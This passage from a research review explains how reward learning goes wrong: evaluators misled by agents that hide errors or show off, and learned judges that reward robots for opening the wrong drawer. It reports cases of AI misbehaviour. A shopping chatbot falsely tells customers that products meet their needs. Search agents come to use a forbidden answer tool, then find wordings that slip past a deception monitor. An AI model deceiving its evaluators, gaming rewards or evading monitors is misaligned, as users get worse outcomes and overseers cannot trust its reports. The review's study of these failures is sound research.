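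In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent installs Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical computing. By default, a successful NumPy installation leaves nothing in the log. The agent can turn on verbose logging to prove that it succeeded, but it loses 1 point for the extra output, which the evaluator would rather not read. A successful NumPy installation earns 5 points, a failed one loses 1, and the two are equally likely. The NumPy step therefore adds 2 points on average with default logging and 1.5 with verbose logging.

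If the evaluator thinks a silent log has only a 10% chance of meaning that NumPy is installed, it values the default installation at −0.25, because successes get little credit and failures are visible. It values the verbose installation at 1.5, so training favours that option. If the evaluator instead puts the chance at 90%, training favours skipping NumPy altogether, which the evaluator values at 4.5 although its true value is zero. Training switches from the verbose installation to skipping NumPy when the chance passes 30%.

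Everything in the verbose log is true, and reading it helps the evaluator judge the attempt more accurately, but displaying it makes the result worse. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who meets with an advisor for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest of the meeting to plan the next steps, but instead spends the whole hour explaining. The advisor learns more about what the student did but has no time left to advise on what to do next.

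Detecting this kind of waste requires knowing what the agent could have achieved without the display, so looking for false statements would not reveal it. The display also has to do more harm than good to count as overjustification. A robot's exaggerated reach doesn't qualify if it helps a human partner more than the detour hurts performance.

The formal definition of overjustification also covers behaviour that informs nobody. In Lang and colleagues' results, skipping NumPy in front of a trusting evaluator counts as both deceptive inflation and overjustification, and the posing hand in the invented example does too under the same definitions. Each achieves less than the best policy and leaves the evaluator no success to underestimate. Only the verbose log is overjustification in the everyday sense.

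### Modelling what the evaluator believes

Lang and colleagues propose treating feedback as a judgment of what the evaluator believed had happened. If someone approves of a clip because the hand seems to be holding the object, the learning algorithm should raise the reward for holding the object, not for placing the hand in front of it. To do this, the algorithm needs to know the evaluator's beliefs B. It can then look for a return function whose averages under those beliefs explain the evaluator's choices.

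Even knowing exactly what the evaluator believes may not be enough to work out the intended rewards. Suppose a real grasp and a pose always produce the same image, and the evaluator is 80% sure that the image shows a grasp. Feedback then determines only 0.8 × R(grasp) + 0.2 × R(pose), where R is the reward for each. Rewards of 1 for the grasp and 0 for the pose give 0.8, but so do rewards of 0 and 4, which would teach the hand to pose. Feedback on a clip of the pose from a clearer angle could distinguish between them.

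In general, the feedback can't distinguish the true return from the true return plus any return function that some reward function can produce and that averages to zero under every belief the evaluator might form. Lang and colleagues call the set of these added functions the *ambiguity*. When it contains only the zero function, the feedback determines the true return up to a constant, and small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the result. This holds in the NumPy example but not in the CUDA example, where a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages.

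The researchers tested the theory with a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they had specified. The learning algorithm received the evaluator's exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of possible trajectories, learned a reward from them and computed the best policy for that reward. With ordinary RLHF, the agent switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly where the theory predicted. The NumPy results also matched the predictions, except in four of the settings tested.

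Lang and colleagues then compared ordinary RLHF with a version that took the evaluator's beliefs into account, using the two CUDA and two NumPy settings described above. Ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy in all four. The belief-aware version chose the right one in three, but still hid errors in setting A. Lang and colleagues attribute its success in setting B to luck, because the feedback there left the reward ambiguous. Their theory therefore explains only the successes in the two NumPy settings. Because the experiment used exact data and fully known beliefs, it tests the mathematics more than it shows how human evaluators behave.

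Real evaluators don't assign probabilities to complete sequences of states. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) therefore represent an evaluator's beliefs with a smaller set of features, such as whether the hand is holding the ball. They suggest adapting large AI models to approximate these features and the evaluator's beliefs about them, but their work is purely theoretical.

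### Tests with language models

Two later studies tested whether language models learn to exploit what a judge can't see, though neither measured overjustification. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained chatbots to advise people on shopping, restaurants and courses. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and judged which of two consultations gave more satisfactory service. It relied on the chatbot for information about the options. The true utility of a purchase was −1 if the product didn't meet the customer's requirement. If it did, the utility was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Buying nothing scored 0.

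As training progressed, satisfaction rose and true utility fell, ending below zero in the shopping task. One chatbot falsely claimed that two products had the 8K screen resolution the customer needed. This is the pattern of deceptive inflation, but it goes beyond Lang and colleagues' model because the judge's main evidence was the chatbot's own words. In their model, observations depend only on the state of the environment.

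To fix this, Liang and colleagues simulated the result of the customer's decision and showed it to the judge before asking for a rating. Training with this hindsight raised true utility along with satisfaction. They then tested two chatbots on 200 people, one trained with hindsight and one without.

| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
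| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, so they gave no hint of the difference in what people ended up with.

Li and colleagues studied agents that answered questions by searching for information but also had access to a forbidden tool that revealed the correct answers. The reward depended only on the final answer. Reinforcement learning raised use of the forbidden tool from under 1% to nearly 100% in all three small models they trained. A success judge who checked only the final answers could have graded every one correctly without detecting the cheating.

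Li and colleagues also tried penalizing the agents whenever a fixed monitoring model flagged possible deception. Use of the forbidden tool fell at first, then rose again. They explain that an agent keeps producing new wordings during training, and once the monitor fails to flag one, the reward makes that wording more common.

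## Agents rewarded when a model can name their skill or their instruction

The people and models that evaluated the robot hand and the shopping chatbots judged whether they had succeeded. In some other training methods, a model tries to infer the arbitrary label or written instruction that the agent was given at the start, and the agent gets a higher reward when the model's guess is better. These are the published rewards closest to pure goal inference. In the simplest of these methods, the agent has no task at all.

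### A reward for being recognizable

*Skill discovery* gives an agent a set of distinct behaviours before anyone has decided what it should do. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity Is All You Need*, start each episode by drawing a label z at random from a fixed list. The policy sees the label and acts on it until the episode ends. A second network, the *discriminator*, sees the state of the environment but not the label, and gives each label a probability q(z | state). At every step the policy earns

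log q(z | state) − log p(z)

where z is the true label and p(z) is the probability of drawing it. In the terms of Bayes' rule, p(z) is the prior and q is an estimate of the posterior, so the reward measures how far the behaviour has raised the judge's belief in the right label.

With 16 equally likely labels, p(z) is 1/16 and the reward is log(16q):

| Probability given to the true label | Reward (natural logarithm) |
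|---|---|
| 1 | log 16 = 2.77 |
| 0.5 | log 8 = 2.08 |
| 1/16 (a blind guess) | 0 |
| 0.01 | log 0.16 = −1.83 |

When the model guesses the label perfectly, the agent earns 2.77, whatever its behaviour achieves. The kitchen robot could earn this maximum at every step by holding the mug at sixteen different heights, one for each label, without going near the sink, and it would earn no more per step by doing sixteen useful chores.

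The term −log p(z) is a constant here, but removing it would change what the agent learns. Without it, the reward would be the logarithm of a probability, which is never above zero, so the agent would do best by ending the episode as soon as it could. With it, the reward is positive whenever the discriminator does better than chance, so the agent has a reason to continue. As with the maze agents that put off reaching their goal, how an episode ends can matter as much as what the judge infers.

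Eysenbach and colleagues tested the method on simulated bodies. A two-legged runner learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. A one-legged hopper learned to balance, hop and dive. A four-legged "ant" learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curve, though none of its skills took it in a straight line. On two classic control problems, some of the skills solved the task although the agent had never received the task's reward. Other skills scored poorly on the tasks, as one would expect when the agent can earn as much reward for falling over as for running.

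Many of the skills were still useful for later tasks. When the researchers took the skill that happened to score best on a task and trained it further with the real reward, it learned faster than a policy that started from scratch. They also used the discriminator to imitate an expert, by finding the skill most likely to have produced the expert's states. The discriminator could choose only among the skills the agent had learned, and the method worked for standing upright, flipping and landing on the face, but not for a handstand.

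### How two networks settle on a private code

The discriminator learns at the same time as the policy, and both do better when the discriminator guesses the label correctly. *Learning More Skills Through Optimistic Exploration* (Strouse, Baumli and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a cooperative communication game. The policy encodes a label in a message, the trajectory, and the discriminator decodes it.

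Suppose that early in training the kitchen robot happens to lean left when its label is 3. The discriminator learns to guess 3 whenever the robot leans left. The policy then gets more reward by leaning left under label 3 and avoiding doing so under the other labels, which makes the discriminator's guesses more accurate. After enough rounds, the discriminator can reliably identify the label from the robot's posture, but nothing in either network's updates has tied the label to a meaning that anyone else would recognize.

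A robot with sixteen distinguishable behaviours can match them to sixteen labels in 16! ways, or about 21 trillion, and every matching earns the full reward. Eysenbach and colleagues solve a small case exactly, with two skills on a square grid and no bonus for random actions. One best solution gives the top half of the grid to one skill and the bottom half to the other. Splitting the grid into left and right halves is equally good, and in both cases the labels can be swapped.

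This freedom is harmless in skill discovery, because the labels have no meaning before training. It would be a serious fault if the sixteen labels were household instructions. The robot could put the mug in the sink whenever it was told to water the plants, and vice versa, and a discriminator trained alongside it would still name the instruction correctly every time.

### Asking for larger differences

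The reward also doesn't depend on how different two behaviours are, as long as the discriminator can tell them apart. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that a slight difference in states is enough. To counter this, they reward the policy for acting as randomly as it can while remaining recognizable.

An invented example shows why this pushes skills apart. A robot signals one of two labels by holding its hand at one of two heights. If it holds perfectly still and the discriminator measures exactly, heights one millimetre apart are enough. But if random actions make the height vary with a standard deviation of 5 millimetres, the best possible guess at that distance is right only 54% of the time. The heights have to be 20 millimetres apart for the best guess to be right 98% of the time.

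A designer can also limit what the discriminator sees. In one experiment the ant had to walk to a series of points, and Eysenbach and colleagues showed the discriminator only the position of its centre of mass. The ant then had to signal a label by moving its whole body instead of, for example, bending a leg, and the resulting skills helped more with the walking task. The improvement came from human knowledge about which differences mattered, and the reward doesn't contain that knowledge.

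Strouse and colleagues identified another reason why skills stay close together. When the agent reaches a place it has never visited, the discriminator has no training data from there and guesses the skill badly, so exploring lowers the agent's reward. They trained several discriminators at once and gave the agent a bonus wherever these disagreed. Disagreement indicates that the discriminators lack data, since they would agree on an uncertain answer if the skills really overlapped.

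The experiments used a grid of four rooms with 104 cells. Each episode lasted 20 steps, and the discriminators saw only the final cell. Without the bonus for disagreement among the discriminators, agents learned fewer than 30 skills and barely left the first room. With it, they learned about three times as many and used all four rooms, and the best runs reached about 90 skills out of a possible 103. A simpler bonus for rarely visited cells worked about as well in this grid. As the discriminators come to agree, the disagreement bonus disappears and leaves only the original reward. That reward is still highest when the discriminators can identify the skill with certainty, and it doesn't favor any cell over another.

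### Recovering the directions from a path

A designer can give the labels a meaning by training the judge on human examples and then stopping its training. Wang and colleagues' navigation agents, introduced earlier, had a judge that learned from people's directions and the matching paths, then stayed fixed while the agent trained. For each new path, the judge calculated the probability of generating the original directions from it, adjusted for their length. Because the judge was fixed, the agent couldn't develop a private code with it, but could still find paths that the judge scored wrongly.

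Wang and colleagues didn't rely on this reward alone. A second reward paid the agent for each step that brought it closer to the target and for stopping within three metres of it. The agents first learned to imitate demonstration paths supplied by the simulator and then trained on the two rewards together. The researchers removed the rewards one after the other and measured the share of attempts that ended near enough to the target:

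| Training | Familiar environments | New environments |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, then both rewards | 67.4% | 42.5% |
| Imitation, then distance and success only | 67.6% | 40.6% |
| Imitation only | 66.9% | 37.7% |

The reconstruction reward added 1.9 percentage points in new environments, on top of the 2.9 points from the distance and success reward. It added nothing in familiar environments. The comparison included no agent trained on the reconstruction reward alone, so it doesn't show what that reward can do by itself.

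In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues let a trained agent practise in the new environments without telling it where any target was. For each set of directions, the agent tried several paths, the judge picked the one from which it could best recover the directions, and the agent learned to imitate that path. The success rate in these environments rose from 42.5% to 61.3%. Practising in a building gives an agent an advantage over one that has never seen it, and Wang and colleagues don't treat the two figures as directly comparable. But the agent imitated only its own attempts, so the gain must have come largely from the judge choosing good ones.

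That agent was already competent, and the judge was choosing among ordinary attempts to follow directions, so there was probably little opportunity for displays. But a high score didn't guarantee success. In one example the agent was told to go down the stairs, turn left, continue to the laundry room and wait there. It followed most of this but failed to recognize the laundry room and stopped 5.5 metres from the target. Its path scored 0.54, while a path that followed a different set of directions perfectly scored 0.53. Most of the words in the first set of directions described parts of the route that the agent had got right, so a mistake about the last few could have little effect on the score.

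### When a visible apple makes the instruction likely

Instead of training a judge, a developer can use a general model that has already learned from large amounts of video and text. *TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of doing this for videos of robots handling objects. The main method is a success judge: the prompt states that the video shows a robot completing a certain task and asks whether the statement is true, and the score is the logarithm of the probability that the model's next word is "True". In the alternative, the prompt stops just before the instruction, and the score is the log-probability that the model would continue with the instruction's exact words.

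Chen and colleagues found the alternative less effective, though they give no figures for it. The completion question worked well. In 497 videos of successful attempts, its scores had an average rank correlation of 0.94 with frame order, so they rose fairly steadily as the robots progressed. The scores also depended on the instruction. When the researchers paired videos with instructions from other tasks, the average log-probability of "True" fell from −1.68 to −5.04, equivalent to a drop in typical probability from 0.19 to 0.006.

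They hypothesize that, in the weaker method, the model gives a high probability to the name of any object in the video. If the video shows an apple and the instruction is to peel the apple, the word "apple" is likely whether or not the robot peels anything.

Showing the model the right object can raise the score more than doing the task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "peel" a probability of 0.02 and "apple" a probability of 0.01 when the table is empty. Placing an apple on the table raises the probability of "apple" to 0.5, which makes the whole instruction 50 times as likely. If the robot then peels the apple and the probability of "peel" rises to 0.4, the instruction becomes only another 20 times as likely. A policy trained on this score would learn to put the right object in front of the camera before it learned to peel it.

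A judge that chose between listed instructions would be harder to mislead this way, provided the list included "wash the apple" and "slice the apple". The sight of the apple would raise the scores of all three instructions about equally, so its effect would cancel when the judge normalized them. Chen and colleagues didn't test such a list or train a robot on the weaker score, so the apple is a plausible explanation for a ranking, not a display they observed in a trained robot.

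### A language model guesses the question

In *Cycle-Consistent Search*, An, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained agents that answer questions by searching for information. A fixed language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the record of the search and writes a guess at the user's question. The reward is how similar in meaning the guess is to the real question, as measured by a separate program. Training does not require correct answers to the questions.

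An agent can earn this reward too easily by typing the user's question into the search engine, because the judge can then copy the question from the query even if the search results are useless. In one example, the user asks which pianist born in 1954 composed *Wenji*. The agent searches for exactly those words, and the results describe Liu Wenjin, a composer born in 1937.

An and colleagues therefore hid part of the record from the judge. They removed the final answer, which often restates the question, and replaced the names in the agent's queries with tags such as "person" or "location". The judge now had to work out the names from the search results. They compared this with three other ways of showing the record and measured accuracy on seven sets of questions:

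| What the judge saw | Average accuracy of the trained agent |
|---|---|
| Queries, results and final answer | 0.561 |
| Queries and results | 0.545 |
| Results only | 0.584 |
| Queries with names hidden, and results | 0.606 |

Hiding the names raised accuracy from 0.545 to 0.606. Removing the final answer but keeping the queries intact didn't help, presumably because the queries alone gave the judge enough to copy. Removing the queries worked better than showing them in full but worse than hiding the names, so the structure of a query helps the judge interpret the results.

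These figures fit the explanation that agents trained with the full record learned to repeat the question, but they don't prove it, because An and colleagues don't report how often the agents did so. Even with the weakest of the four rewards, trained agents did better than the same model without this training, which averaged 0.486 when prompted to search step by step.

With the names hidden, the reward did about as well as one based on correct answers. The agent in the table scored 0.606, compared with 0.601 when it was rewarded for matching the reference answer. A second agent scored 0.636 against 0.649, and the largest scored 0.662 against 0.649. An and colleagues also trained agents using a model that graded their searches and answers against a list of criteria. All three agents scored higher with the reconstruction reward than with that judge, by 0.026 to 0.057. So a reward based on inferring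 the goal can outperform one based on a model's direct judgment of quality.

The judge's instructions probably help. They tell it to reconstruct a question only if the search results support every part of it, and otherwise to write "N/A", which looks little like any real question. The reward therefore depends on both whether the judge can infer the goal and whether the evidence supports it. A judge told only to guess the agent's goal might reward the failed search about *Wenji*, since "pianist born in 1954" stays visible after the name is hidden.

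Question answering also suits this kind of reward unusually well, because the judge needs much of the same information to reconstruct the question as the agent needs to answer it. The connection is looser in the kitchen, where a robot can reveal that it is meant to put the mug in the sink without moving the mug any closer. Even in question answering, the judge never sees the final answer, so an agent that searched well and then answered wrongly would get the same reward as one that answered correctly.

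### An agent that judges its own intent

For agents that operate computers and phones, the evidence is less direct. In *Iron*, Ying, Bu and colleagues (2026) used the same model to act and to judge. The model looks at the actions so far and the current screen, describes the apparent intent, and then estimates the probability that this description matches the instruction. That probability guides a search through possible actions and helps decide which attempts to keep. The model then learns to imitate the kept attempts through supervised training, so no reinforcement learning algorithm maximizes the probability.

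An agent that trains together with its own judge could develop signals that only it can read, and outside judges should then agree with it less as training goes on. Ying and colleagues checked the scores from outside, using 150 samples at each stage of training. The accuracy of the match judgments rose from 74.5% to 92.5%, and agreement with another model, GPT-5.4, rose from 0.48 to 0.82 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

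The score's contribution is harder to determine. When the researchers removed it, success on a set of phone tasks fell from 21.1% to 19.7%, and success on OSWorld, a set of desktop and web tasks, fell from 5.95% to 5.35%. The OSWorld percentages fit a test of 336 tasks; if so, the OSWorld drop would be two tasks. Removing a filter that discarded repetitive, illogical or broken attempts lowered success much more, to 10.9% on the phone tasks and 2.1% on OSWorld.

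None of these experiments settles how a goal-inference reward behaves under long and heavy optimization. An and colleagues trained for 300 steps, with a small penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The clearest test would track the judge's posterior and an independent measure of success over a much longer run, and record which displays appeared when the two diverged.

### Changing the instruction to fit the attempt

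*Hindsight relabelling* also asks a model what goal a trajectory suggests, but if an agent fails at one task and happens to complete another, the developer keeps the trajectory and replaces the original instruction with the model's answer. In *AgentHER*, Ding (2026) gives the example of an agent that compares seven suppliers and finds one just above the price limit. The agent has failed the original request, but its work is a good demonstration of a comparison without that limit. *Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting* (2025) gives a model a summary of what happened and prompts it to list every goal an agent could pursue. Ying and colleagues also relabel failed attempts.

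Here the developer uses the inferred goal as a training label, not as a reward. The agent gains nothing by appearing to pursue the instruction it received, because the developer will change that instruction to match what it did. If a robot held a mug out towards the sink, for example, the developer would relabel the attempt "hold the mug out towards the sink" and train on it.

If the model names the goal that the pose suggests instead of the result, the failed attempt enters the training data as a demonstration of putting the mug in the sink. To prevent this, Ding requires the observations to support every claim in the new instruction and has two different models approve it. People who checked the relabelled web tasks judged 97.1% of them correct.

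## A robot that opens the wrong drawer while its reward rises

In a simulator, a program can check which objects moved, so researchers can track a judge's score alongside the true outcome. In October 2026, Luo and colleagues did this for robot policies trained against Robometer, a success judge that scores video of an attempt against an instruction. They told the robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Training increased how often it opened that drawer, but also increased how often it opened the upper drawer instead, by about the same amount. Most developers would take the first increase as proof that the reward worked.

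### The drawer experiment

The upper drawer was partly open from the start. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 millimetres open. If the middle drawer fell short and the upper one ended more than 20 millimetres further open than it started, the attempt was a *wrong-object failure*, meaning the robot performed the instructed action on an object the instruction did not name. In most of the remaining failures, the robot made little progress on anything. These classifications came from the simulator's record of the drawers' positions, which the reward models never saw.

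The policy was a diffusion model that turned camera images into short sequences of movements. It had learned from demonstrations, without any learned reward. At that point it succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Each reinforcement learning run then took 40 rounds of 126 attempts. The reward for each attempt was Robometer's probability of success at the last of its eight frames. The control runs differed only in the reward, which was how far the middle drawer had actually opened, as a fraction of the required 54 millimetres.

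The table shows how the results changed over 512 test attempts, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success probability | +10.2 (6.8 to 13.6) | +10.9 (7.3 to 14.5) |
| RoboReward's score | +5.9 (1.2 to 10.6) | +11.6 (8.0 to 15.4) |
| Robometer's progress score, with early stopping | +5.7 (2.5 to 8.9) | +11.1 (7.7 to 14.5) |
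| True completion | +13.9 (9.5 to 18.3) | +1.6 (−2.0 to 5.2) |

All five runs trained with Robometer as the reward increased both success and wrong-object failures. The five runs trained with true completion as the reward increased success at least as much, and their small increase in wrong-object failures is within the margin of error. Three more runs with each reward gave similar results. Across all sixteen runs, Robometer training increased wrong-object failures by 8.3 points more than completion training did (p = 0.0002).

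The third row uses the recipe Robometer's developers published for reinforcement learning. The robot receives a penalty at each step, reduced by the progress Robometer estimates, and the attempt counts as finished once the success probability passes 0.6. In a separate set of drawer attempts, 89% of wrong-object failures passed that threshold, compared with 73% of successes. The wrong-object failures also passed it earlier, at step 236 of 300 on average, compared with step 295 for successes, so the robot stopped receiving penalties sooner.

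Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different drawer layout and a policy that had already trained on learned rewards. Success rose by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8. They used the same random seeds before and after training, so they could follow individual attempts. Training mostly led the robot to open a drawer, either the right one or the wrong one, in attempts that had previously achieved little. Across five runs, 302 of these attempts became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures, while only 45 successes became wrong-object failures.

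They then ran the policies from the first layout, without further training, on a real robot arm facing a cabinet that matched the simulated one. Each row covers 120 trials.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained against Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The 14.2-point difference between the last two rows has a wide interval, from 4.2 to 25.0, but the results were consistent across runs. The three Robometer policies each opened the wrong drawer in 9 to 11 of 40 trials, and the three completion policies each did so in 3 to 5.

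### What the judges had learned about instructions

Robometer's developers had tried to prevent this kind of mistake. *Robometer* describes how they trained a general vision-language model on over a million trajectories to predict progress, success and which of two attempts better followed an instruction. For some training pairs, they combined videos of two different tasks with the instruction for only one, and set the target progress for the other video to zero. On new recordings, Robometer separated matching from mismatched instructions more clearly than the other models they tested.

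Two videos drawn from a collection that large will usually differ in much more than which of two similar drawers moved. A model can therefore learn to recognize the type of task and still ignore which object the instruction names. Luo and colleagues found this pattern when they rescored 3,584 drawer attempts with altered instructions:

| Instruction given to Robometer | Attempts that opened the middle drawer | Attempts that opened only the upper drawer |
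|---|---|---|
| "open the middle drawer" | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| "open the top drawer" | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| "pick up the cup" | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Robometer distinguished opening a drawer from picking up a cup. But when the instruction named the top drawer, it still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle drawer.

RoboReward's training seems better suited to the problem. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) paired videos of successful attempts with instructions that the videos fulfilled only partly or not at all. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot might get the instruction to put the pepper on a shelf. Yet when the instruction was "open the top drawer", RoboReward gave attempts that opened the middle drawer an average of 4.91 out of 5, and attempts that opened the top drawer an average of 4.83.

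*Robometer* had reported that RoboReward often gave its highest score to a robot that picked up the wrong object, and that training reinforced the mistake. Luo and colleagues found the same fault in Robometer itself and showed that the fault can persist while success rises.

### Why the usual checks passed

Developers commonly check a reward model by measuring how well it separates successes from failures. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A perfect reward model has an AUROC of 1, and one that scores at random has 0.5. Below 0.5, failures tend to score higher than successes.

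On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850, which looks good. But of the 424 failures, only 72 were wrong-object failures, and the other 352 were mostly easy to recognize. The overall figure is an average of the AUROCs for the two groups, weighted by their size:

0.850 = (72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914

Robometer was barely better than chance at telling successes from wrong-object failures. If it had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the first term would have fallen to zero, but the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76. Something similar happened in the second layout, where the AUROC was 0.372 for successes against wrong-object failures and 0.813 overall. In 13 of the 16 highest-scoring attempts, the robot had opened the wrong drawer.

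Lee and colleagues give evidence for checking a reward model's accuracy. In three simulated tasks, reward models that were more accurate on held-out attempts produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. This is compatible with the drawer results, because Lee and colleagues measured policies by success rate, which also rose under Robometer. On a real robot arm, training with RoboReward raised success at opening a drawer from 10% to 80%, but a success rate doesn't show how the remaining attempts failed.

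The other common check, whether success rises during training, would miss the drawer policy but catch cruder failures. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* describes a simulated robot whose task was to assemble a nut. Its reward from a vision-language model rose throughout training, but it never succeeded. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) also found high predicted progress and low true success when they trained robots from scratch with GPT-5 or Gemini as the judge.

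### How training reweights behaviour

A formula for *KL-regularized optimization* explains why both outcomes grew. This kind of training maximizes the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, similar to the trust region for robot motion. If π₀ is the starting policy, π the new one and r(τ) the reward for trajectory τ, the quantity to maximize is

J(π) = E_π[r(τ)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

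E_π is the average over trajectories that the new policy produces. KL(π ‖ π₀), the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is the average of log(π(τ)/π₀(τ)) over the same trajectories. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. A smaller β weakens the penalty and so makes the optimization stronger.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, discuss the solution for language models, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof for whole trajectories. The proof starts by defining a candidate policy,

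π\*(τ) = π₀(τ) × exp(r(τ)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(τ) = β log(π\*(τ)/π₀(τ)) + β log Z

Substituting this for the reward in J, the terms with π₀ cancel and leave

J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is largest when the divergence is zero, so the best policy is π\*. Under π\*, the probability of each trajectory is proportional to its probability under the starting policy times exp(reward/β). Korbak and colleagues point out that this has the form of Bayes' rule, with the starting policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

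This example applies the formula to a hypothetical robot whose attempts have three possible outcomes. Before training, 20% of attempts succeed, 10% are wrong-object failures and 70% achieve nothing. A success scores 0.7, a wrong-object failure 0.6 and an attempt that achieves nothing 0.1, so the average score is 0.27. The last two columns of the table show what happens if the scores for successes and wrong-object failures are swapped.

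| Penalty β | Success | Wrong object | Success, scores swapped | Wrong object, scores swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| 1 | 30% | 13% | 27% | 15% |
| 0.25 | 61% | 20% | 45% | 34% |
| 0.05 | 94% | 6% | 21% | 79% |
| 0.02 | over 99% | under 1% | 1% | 99% |

For β = 0.25 and the original scores, the old shares are multiplied by exp(2.8), exp(2.4) and exp(0.4), or about 16.4, 11.0 and 1.5. Dividing the products by their sum gives new shares of 61% for successes, 20% for wrong-object failures and 19% for useless attempts. Wrong-object failures double even though the judge correctly scores them below successes, because both outcomes replace useless attempts.

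As optimization gets stronger, an outcome becomes more common as long as its score is above the policy's current average. With the original scores, wrong-object failures reach about 20% and then decline once the average passes 0.6, since few useless attempts are left to replace and successes score higher. With the scores swapped, success rises at first and then collapses. A developer who looked only at early training would see success rise in both cases.

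In the drawer experiment, successes initially had an average reward of 0.64 and wrong-object failures 0.61. The average over all attempts was 0.32 because the other failures averaged about 0.18, so the formula predicts that both successes and wrong-object failures will become more common under weak optimization. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derived the same condition in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* for language models that agree with a user's false beliefs. Agreement becomes more common under weak optimization if agreeing answers receive a higher average reward than corrections, but a few answers with extremely high rewards can reverse the direction under strong optimization.

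To test how closely the formula matched their results, Luo and colleagues reweighted the starting policy's attempts until the average Robometer score had risen as much as it did in training. This predicted 9.7 points more success and 7.2 points more wrong-object failures. The actual increases, averaged over all eight runs, were 10.0 and 10.2 points. An exact match would be surprising, because reweighting only changes how often the old behaviours occur, while training can also produce new ones.

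A simpler experiment left the diffusion model unchanged and trained only the choice among 24 fixed noise inputs to it. Across 26 combinations of task, reward, algorithm and object colour, the predicted changes had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the measured changes in wrong-object failures and 0.79 with the measured changes in success. Some runs collapsed as badly as the invented example. In one, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, and successes fell from 12 to 4.

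The formula doesn't require the policy to signal anything. Opening the upper drawer counts as a display, but the robot did it in one attempt out of seven before it had received any learned reward. Training made it more common because it looked like progress. A robot can open the wrong drawer without any model of who is watching, unlike an arm that exaggerates its reach because of what an observer will infer. Schroeder and colleagues describe another way to earn a score for plausible progress. All the judges they examined gave moderate scores to robots that had brought things close together or lined them up without finishing the task.

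### Predicting the outcome from the position of two cubes

The formula uses only the starting policy's attempts and their scores, so it can predict what training will do. Luo and colleagues tested such predictions on a second simulated task, in which a robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block with a decoy cube nearby. The decoy was either blue or a slightly different red. Half of the demonstrations showed the decoy being stacked, and the starting policy mostly chose a cube by position rather than colour.

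If the robot starts to prefer one position, it takes more cubes from there and fewer from the other. Decoy stacks then replace correct stacks rather than failed attempts, so they should become more common only if they score higher than correct stacks. With the two red cubes, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks from the second position, whichever cube the robot had used.

| Placement | Average score, decoy stacks | Average score, correct stacks | Prediction for decoy stacks | Decoy stacks before and after training |
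|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target first, near-red decoy second | 0.67 | 0.55 | Increase | 20% → 69% |
| Target second, near-red decoy first | 0.52 | 0.73 | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| Target first, near-red or blue decoy second | 0.45 | 0.67 | No increase | 18% → 0% |

Luo and colleagues made their three predictions before training, and all three were right. With the two red cubes in their first placement, the reward taught the robot to stack the decoy. When the researchers swapped the cubes, the same reward raised correct stacking to 88%. When they trained on true success in the first placement, the robot stopped stacking the decoy.

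The second row shows why the choice of comparison matters. The decoy stacks there scored 0.52, well above the average of 0.34 for all attempts, so the rule that worked for the drawers would have wrongly predicted an increase. For the third prediction, applying the formula to the near-red decoy alone would have suggested that the robot would come to favour the decoy. Luo and colleagues predicted the opposite because the policy made one choice of position for both colours, and the blue decoy scored very low. Using the method therefore requires first finding out which behaviours the policy trades against each other.

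### A check before training

The same comparison can screen a reward before anyone trains on it. The developer runs the starting policy, labels each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and scores all the attempts with the proposed reward. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the other attempts, training will probably make them more common. In these experiments the check took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. On a real robot, a person can label the attempts by watching the videos. On the physical cabinet, the starting policy's wrong-object failures scored 0.59 on average, against 0.10 for all its trials, so the check would have flagged the problem there too.

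The check was correct in all nine studies in which Luo and colleagues trained the full policy. It predicted an increase in five and no increase in the other four, and they made seven of the nine predictions before training. This is good evidence for the method, though the nine studies cover only two simulated tasks and share a few starting policies. The hardware trials cover only the drawers.

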